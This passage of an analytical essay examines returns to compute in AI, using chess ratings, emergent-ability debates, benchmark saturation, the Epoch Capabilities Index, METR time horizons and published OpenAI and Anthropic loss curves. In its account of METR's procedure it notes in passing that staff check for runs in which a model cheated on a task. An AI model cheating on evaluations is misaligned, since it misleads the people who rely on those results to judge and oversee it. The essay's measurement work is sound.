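Some of these estimates are shaky. The protein figure comes from five data points, and the oil figure comes from a single company, after the researchers removed a trend toward harder drilling sites. Still, the owners of these systems kept paying for more computing power, and the amount behind US weather forecasts grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. Thompson and colleagues stress that this was affordable only because chips kept getting cheaper, and they expect progress in such fields to slow if that stops. The brute-force comparison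 therefore identifies a real weakness, dependence on exponentially growing inputs, but it does not show that an approach has failed.

### Constants that keep falling

The threefold saving that Ord cites recurs every year. One such saving matters little when the next halving of the reducible loss takes 49 to 91 times the compute, but if the savings continued, better methods alone would provide the equivalent of that increase in about four years. The comparison with an exponential-time algorithm leaves this out because it assumes that the constant falls slowly relative to the size of the next step.

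The exponent may also change. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by members of the same group, which found that much algorithmic progress depends on scale. Such methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs, which amounts to a better exponent. Even a small change would matter. If a new method raised the corrected Chinchilla exponent by a tenth, from 0.178 to 0.196, halving the reducible loss would take about 34 times the compute instead of 49. However, Liu and Gore found only a constant-factor gain from the Muon algorithm. Ord's premise may hold for many improvements, but it looks too strong as a general rule.

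### A scale with no natural unit

The argument so far has been about loss, but most people care about capability, which has no definite unit as loss does. If one model beats another on nearly every test, we can reasonably call it more capable. Nobody knows how to establish that it is twice as capable, or that the gap between two models is as large as the gap between two others.

This would be a minor annoyance if the choice of scale only changed the numbers. Unfortunately, it also changes the kind of returns. Suppose a score rises logarithmically with compute:

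Y = b × ln C

Someone else may prefer to record V = e^(m×Y), where m is any positive number. The new scale puts all models in the same order as the old one. But substituting the first formula into the second gives

V = C^(m×b)

Returns on this scale are diminishing if m × b is below 1, proportional if it equals 1, and increasing if it is above 1. Both scales fit the same test results equally well, so more testing of the same kind cannot show which is right.

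A less abstract case is a model that works through a task in steps and fails if any step goes wrong. In this invented example, every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step:

| Compute | Steps done correctly | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 17 steps |
| 10 | 98% | 34 steps |
| 100 | 99% | 69 steps |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 138 steps |

Someone who follows the middle column will think that progress is stalling, since the gains are 2 points, then 1, then half a point. In the last column, each tenfold increase adds more steps than the one before. (Measured against compute itself, returns are diminishing in both columns.)

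Which column matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. Success cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between the most expensive models and cheap ones. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and will keep gaining from larger models. Fogelson and colleagues prove more generally that if two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the gap between them on any measure with an upper limit shrinks to zero in the long run. On a measure without a limit, and under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

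Some researchers have tried using the spread of human ability as a unit. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a model gains about one human standard deviation for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, but calls this approximation messy. A standard deviation describes how rare a level of skill is among people, and equal steps in rarity need not be equally useful. The unit also can't be calibrated above the level of the best human.

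### Chess engines

Chess is an easier case, because players agree on what counts as success and there are decades of records. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in speed went with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 points per doubling. The returns are logarithmic because each additional move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to evaluate. If each player has ten possible moves in every position, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Newer programs also had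 better software, which probably accounts for part of the 242 points. But the team behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue estimated a gain of about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, so hardware seems to have a large effect.

With the software held fixed, each doubling of compute can bring a smaller gain than the last. When two copies of the chess engine Houdini 3 played each other, one with twice the computing budget of the other, the advantage was 303 points at about 4,000 positions per move and 79 points at about 4 million.

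Chess programs overtook the best human players, though on these figures alone an investor in 1960 might have expected them to disappoint. Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By 2021 the best engine was rated 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. (The exact gap means little because ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, as the Stockfish project explains in its user notes.) Progress was fairly regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth more than ten years of ordinary progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. Logarithmic returns were enough to overtake humans because computing power grew exponentially while the best human ratings changed little.

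In the chess data, the elasticity also depends heavily on the unit. A tenfold increase in speed adds 242 rating points, which multiplies a program's odds against any given opponent by about 4. The elasticity is therefore 0.6 in winning odds, compared with 0.05 in rating points. The 0.05 is itself partly arbitrary because Elo ratings have no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change the predictions for any game, but it would lower the elasticity for a program rated 2,000 from about 0.05 to 0.035.

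Doubling the compute doubles the odds of winning if it adds 120 rating points. Measured by those odds, Houdini had increasing returns at small compute budgets, where a doubling multiplied its odds by 5.7, and diminishing returns at large ones, where a doubling multiplied them by 1.6. Its returns in rating points diminished throughout.

These figures are for computation during play, so they resemble inference more than training. Training shows a similar pattern in simpler games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes Jones's finding that the ratings of programs that learned the board game Hex by playing themselves rose with the logarithm of training compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. They point out that such results are power laws when playing strength is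 expressed in terms of the odds of winning.

Adding computing power to a chess program now brings almost no return for someone who only wants to beat humans. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can defeat a world champion. Spending reflects this. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of chess systems peaked around the Kasparov matches and then fell.

### Which kinds of match can be tested

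"Capability has grown in proportion to compute" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. Several narrower claims do have one, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A specific output grows in proportion to compute | Elasticity on a scale with a true zero, such as winning odds or task length, for models that differ only in compute |
| Progress per year is steady | Results on comparable tests over many years, with a reason to treat equal steps on the scale as equal |
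| Each step costs no more than the last | The full cost of reaching successive levels, including research |
| AI passes a useful threshold | Performance on a specified task, and the total cost of first achieving it |
| The next investment pays for itself | The extra benefit from the next model and its extra cost |

Success at a threshold can make up for poor returns on the way there, as it did in chess. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, raises the same possibility for inference compute: a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem where a $100 query would fail. Its author is unsure how often this happens. The frequency matters because an average over many tasks could hide a few results worth the whole expense.

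The last claim in the table avoids the problem of the missing unit. The elasticity of value with respect to compute is the product of two others:

value per compute = (value per capability) × (capability per compute)

Each term is an elasticity. Changing the scale used to measure capability changes both terms on the right, and the changes cancel out. On Ord's scale, where accuracy rises as the 20th root of compute, value would have to grow as the 20th power of accuracy to grow in proportion to compute. This only means that value doubles when compute doubles, even though a 20th power sounds absurd.

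To match spending, value has to grow as fast as the cost of compute, which grows more slowly than the amount of compute because compute gets cheaper. If the compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year and their cost grows 3.5-fold, value has to grow 3.5-fold. To test whether it does, an analyst would need to know how much more a new model is worth than the old one would have been at the same date, and how much of the difference came from compute. Total revenue is much easier to find, but it measures the average return, and a developer deciding on its next training run needs to know the marginal return.

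## Returns measured by tests and by length of task

Loss is an average over every token a model predicts, while a test score depends on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. A small fall in loss can therefore leave a score unchanged or raise it from almost zero to almost perfect. Returns to compute also look very different depending on the measure. Scores on single tests flatten as they approach 100%, while Epoch AI's index of many tests has climbed steadily and the length of tasks models can complete has grown exponentially.

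### How a small fall in loss changes a score

Suppose a test asks for the result of a long multiplication, and the answer is ten tokens long. If a model has probability p of getting each token right, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss on these tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
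| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Between the first and last rows, the model goes from useless to fairly reliable at multiplication. If one in 10,000 tokens of its test text is part of a multiplication answer like this, its average loss falls by only 0.00007 nats, too little to notice on a chart.

A model's loss can also fall without its test scores rising. For example, a model can lower its loss by learning the set phrases of legal notices without getting better at arithmetic. Even when its arithmetic does improve, its score hardly moves while the questions are still far too hard. If a question takes ten independent steps, raising the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 60% raises the chance of a correct answer only from 0.1% to 0.6%. A test score plotted against ability usually follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom,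 steep in the middle and flat again at the top.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers began to argue about the lower bend of that curve in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one of their examples, adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scores rose sharply. If many abilities emerge this way, past returns are a poor guide to the returns from the next tenfold increase in compute.

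Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produced most of the jumps. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, based on how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

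Later work supports part of each position. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described how OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate, which removes much of the bend in the curve. But in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on some tests, even with smooth scoring rules, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

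So a jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The jump may still matter to users, because an answer such as a bank balance is wrong if even one digit is wrong.

### Why scores flatten near the top

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and it saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, treats the flattening of scores near the maximum as evidence that scaling has nearly reached its limit. The essay relates training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. On Shukla's curve, models reach 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. Shukla summarizes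 the upper part of the curve as 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase.

Any score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten, though, whatever happens to the ability behind it. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by four:

| Compute | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | |
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 30 |
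| 100 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 1.1 |

This invented model improves by the same factor at every step, but in the last column its progress seems to have nearly stopped. Shukla's curve is close to this pattern. At a score of 90%, gaining points at a rate of 12 per tenfold increase means the odds of a correct answer are growing at a rate of about 3.8 times per tenfold increase.

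Shukla also fit the curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times Shukla's figure. Anthropic has not published the compute for Claude 4.1. Shukla uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the 2022 scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute works out to 0.154. The curve also does not fit GPT-4, which used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When Wang and colleagues introduced MMLU-Pro in 2024, the best score was 72.6%, by the later GPT-4o.

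Wrong answer keys can make scores flatten sooner. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test, contain errors, so a perfect model would score below 100%. Finding out whether ability itself is flattening requires harder questions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines easy and hard benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability:

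predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test. If two models have no benchmark in common, the program can still compare them through other models that took both sets of benchmarks.

The formula only fixes differences in ability, so Epoch AI has to choose the zero and the size of a point, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is therefore not twice as capable as one at 80. On any one benchmark, each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, as in a chess rating. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an invented slope of 0.1, models at 136, 150, 164 and 178 would score 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%.

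Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scores 144, and GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. ECI scores therefore kept rising at the usual pace after MMLU-Pro scores had flattened. By mid-August, no model in the data had overtaken Claude Fable 5 and the trend line had reached 164.5, but that 2-point gap is within the range Epoch AI expects from chance. The ECI also kept to a straight line when OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, an acceleration described in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

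The speed-up of 2024 may be narrower than it appears from the single number. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found a faster trend in three of them (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). The fourth, which gave models unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL training is easy to use because a computer can check the answers. The timing also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous blogger, points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two.

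### METR's time horizon

An ECI score has no meaning outside the index. The evaluation group METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human expert. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on tasks the model completes.

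METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean. It then gives the model the same instructions, with tools for running code, and lets it try each task six times. Staff check for runs in which the model cheated. METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results:

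ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. At the 50% horizon, the left side of the equation is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, a model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, about a fifth as long. METR found roughly the same ratio between 80% and 50% horizons in 2025.

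| Model | Released | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

These estimates come from different versions of METR's set of tasks. The horizon doubled about every 4.7 months from the first row to the last. METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the recent doubling time closer to four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

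A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Test scores can flatten while time horizons keep growing exponentially. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give a simple reason in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a task has n steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length it completes half the time:

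n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

The length n is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. When the accuracy p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, however low the rate already is.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave over many steps, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. At each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were almost perfect at the first turn.

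Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, however, partly because models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier mistakes. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the worse the model did later. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided it. Such models also completed far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed over 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered without reasoning completed only a few.

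The planted-error effect matters on tasks where a model can go back and repair its work, but not on tasks that a single error ruins, where the run has already failed after the first error. Repair also lets a model complete much longer tasks. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it can complete a 693-step task half the time, compared with a 69-step task without repair.

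METR's data offer a partial check on the assumptions. If errors came at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon. METR found about a fifth, so success falls more gradually with task length than the simple formula predicts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that all of an AI's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given the length of the task. Models often seem to fail because they can't do particular tasks, and less because of chance errors spread evenly over the steps.

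The constant-error formula may still be a good rough guide. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a constant-error curve with METR's on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that results about the number of steps don't apply to human working time without some further link between the two.

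### Criticisms of time horizons

The human times are less certain than the neat curves suggest. METR has no valid measured time for 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 in its enlarged set of January 2026. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A consistent error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest experts, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

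METR's tasks have also become too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR staff warned against relying on such figures. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. In May 2026 METR marked all measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable. A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but a set of tasks can measure only up to a limit, so it can saturate too. Saturation here makes it unclear how high the horizon is, whereas in a percentage score it makes progress look as if it has stopped.

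METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis, from October 2026, dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with human time from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose nearly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical models predicted held-out results better than the standard method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for AIs of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fall in the flat region.

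This weakens the idea that each doubling is an equal step in ability, particularly for 2023 and 2024. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's chart may therefore record ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian add that the near-linear relation may not continue for tasks longer than those available now.

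Other critics doubt that the tasks represent ordinary work. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most at the time, and that many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises of the kinds developers train on. METR itself found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

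Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their internal AI use. Extending METR's measure with the ECI gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. The ratios are probably rough, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation into a range that METR calls unreliable and some tasks inside a company may be impossible for anyone. Still, their direction agrees with METR's finding about messy tasks. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which would matter more for returns than a gap of constant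 size.

### What each scale implies about compute

Compute in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, so each trend can be expressed as a return to compute. The last column attributes the whole improvement to training compute, including the part that came from better methods and from longer reasoning during use, which also makes models more expensive to run.

| Measure | Gain per year | Return if compute gets all the credit |
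|---|---|---|
| ECI before reasoning models | 6 points | 9 points per tenfold increase |
| ECI since September 2024 | 14 points | 20 points per tenfold increase |
| Time horizon, seven-month doubling | 3.3-fold | Elasticity of 0.74 |
| Time horizon, four-month doubling | Eightfold | Elasticity of 1.3 |

Returns to training compute are logarithmic when measured by the ECI. When measured by time horizon, they were somewhat less than proportional at the old pace of growth and are more than proportional at the new one. The cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, which growth in the time horizon nearly matched at its old pace and well exceeds at its new one. These results are compatible because capability has no natural unit.

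Comparing models from one family shows the effect of compute more clearly. Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models on similar amounts of text, and the largest used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. Epoch AI scores them at 115, 125 and 129, or about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters added only 3.5 points for about six times the compute. The intervals around these scores are wide, especially for the smallest model. Meta also increased only the model size, so a better balance between size and data might have gained more. Even so, 8 points is far below the 20 in the table.

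Suppose that a model's error rate per step falls in proportion to its reducible loss. The step formula and the corrected Chinchilla constants then imply that increasing compute fivefold each year would lengthen time horizons by a factor of only 1.33 a year, compared with 3.3 to 8 in METR's trends. Either errors on tasks fall much faster than loss does, or most of the growth in time horizons came from something other than larger pretraining runs.

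## Whether the trend has held in the largest models

Hoffmann and colleagues derived their 2022 scaling law from models far smaller than today's largest. Losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show that pretraining has kept improving since late 2024. Press reports at that time had suggested that bigger models were no longer improving as expected, and many readers concluded that scaling had stopped working. OpenAI's loss barely changed between 2023 and 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. But both companies plotted their losses against dates rather than training compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from more compute.

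### Diminishing returns and a wall

Under every scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, three successive tenfold increases take a reducible loss of 0.20 to 0.13, then 0.09, then 0.06. The law predicts these diminishing returns. Scaling would have hit a wall if a run did worse than the law predicts, for example by lowering the loss from 0.09 only to 0.08. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes this distinction in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, arguing that complaints of diminishing returns should refer to results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws.

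A model can disappoint people while its loss is exactly on trend, because a lower loss may not improve the abilities they care about. To show that the trend has broken, someone needs the model's loss, its training compute, and a prediction of that loss from smaller runs. In 2024, almost nobody outside the companies training these models had any of these.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that there was no wall.

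OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model so far and very expensive to use, and many early users thought it was better than GPT-4o in ways they found hard to describe. It was also hard to train. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how the team had to rethink nearly every stage, from coordinating chips to handling data, and came to see learning more from limited new data as the key to further progress.

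The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 should have been smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because compute grew by less. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, while Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that GPT-4.5 took roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, the second jump should be a little over half the size of the first.

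GPT-4.5's test results also look ordinary for a tenfold increase in training compute. It scores 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That difference is close to the 8 or 9 points per tenfold increase seen in older models, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's compute and the comparison is loose. GPT-4.5 probably seemed poor because OpenAI already had a better model, the reasoning model o1, which owed its gains to RL training and scores 142.5 on the same index.

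### OpenAI's record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, and that most other AI methods only harness the intelligence produced by training models to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help competitors, but gives priority to shared safety standards. For example, developers could agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models well enough.

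OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out text from the company's own code. The last column below is e^−loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Base model | Year | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
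| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These losses are far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.82 because code is much more predictable than the mixed text in DeepMind's dataset.

Raschka welcomed the chart as evidence that pretraining is not plateauing. That is clearly true of 2026, but OpenAI's loss nearly plateaued for almost three years before the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

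Labels on Pachocki's chart also link levels of loss to what models could do. From these labels, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) guesses in *gw's Shortform* that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such links are much easier to draw afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

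By a rough test, GPT-4.5 did worse than the scaling law predicts. OpenAI's unreleased model reached a loss of 0.732 on this code, so the floor, the loss no model can go below, must be lower than that. GPT-4's loss was therefore at least 0.18 above the floor. The corrected Chinchilla exponent implies that ten times the compute should have cut this gap by about a third, bringing the loss to 0.85 or lower, but GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. At face value, this is a wall in Gwern's sense, although later models got past it.

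The result depends on several uncertain numbers. Karpathy's factor of ten is approximate, and the exponent comes from a different kind of text. OpenAI also adopted a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the same total error is spread over fewer tokens, and GPT-4's 0.91 would be about 0.96 on the new scale. The law would then predict 0.88 for GPT-4.5 if the floor is just below 0.732, and GPT-4.5 would be on trend. With a much lower floor, GPT-4.5 would still fall short.

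### A fall seven times as fast

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses over time, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is between four and ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site. The wide range is unsurprising, since the record has only 13 models and the second line covers less than a year.

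Standard scaling laws would suggest that the annual fall in loss gets smaller over time. If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss shrinks by about 25% a year. A reducible loss of 0.20 would fall by 0.050 in the first year, 0.037 in the second and 0.028 in the third. For the annual fall to grow sevenfold, the growth rate of compute or of some other factor must have changed.

It is unclear, however, which of the two periods was abnormal. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.64 and compute grew fivefold every year from GPT-4 onwards, the loss should have fallen from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 at the end of 2025 and 0.73 in November 2026. OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.73, but GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was still close to GPT-4. OpenAI may therefore have fallen behind the usual trend for almost three years and then caught up in one, without any lasting change in the returns to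 compute. This calculation doesn't test the scaling law, because the floor was chosen to fit the endpoint.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own losses. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. 机器之心 lists the values:

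| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two companies used different text and possibly different tokenizers, so Claude 1's loss being only about a third of GPT-4's does not show that Claude 1 was the better predictor. The yearly falls are not comparable either, because a fall of 0.02 could be a large part of the reducible loss on one dataset and a small part on another. The useful evidence is therefore mostly in the shape of each curve.

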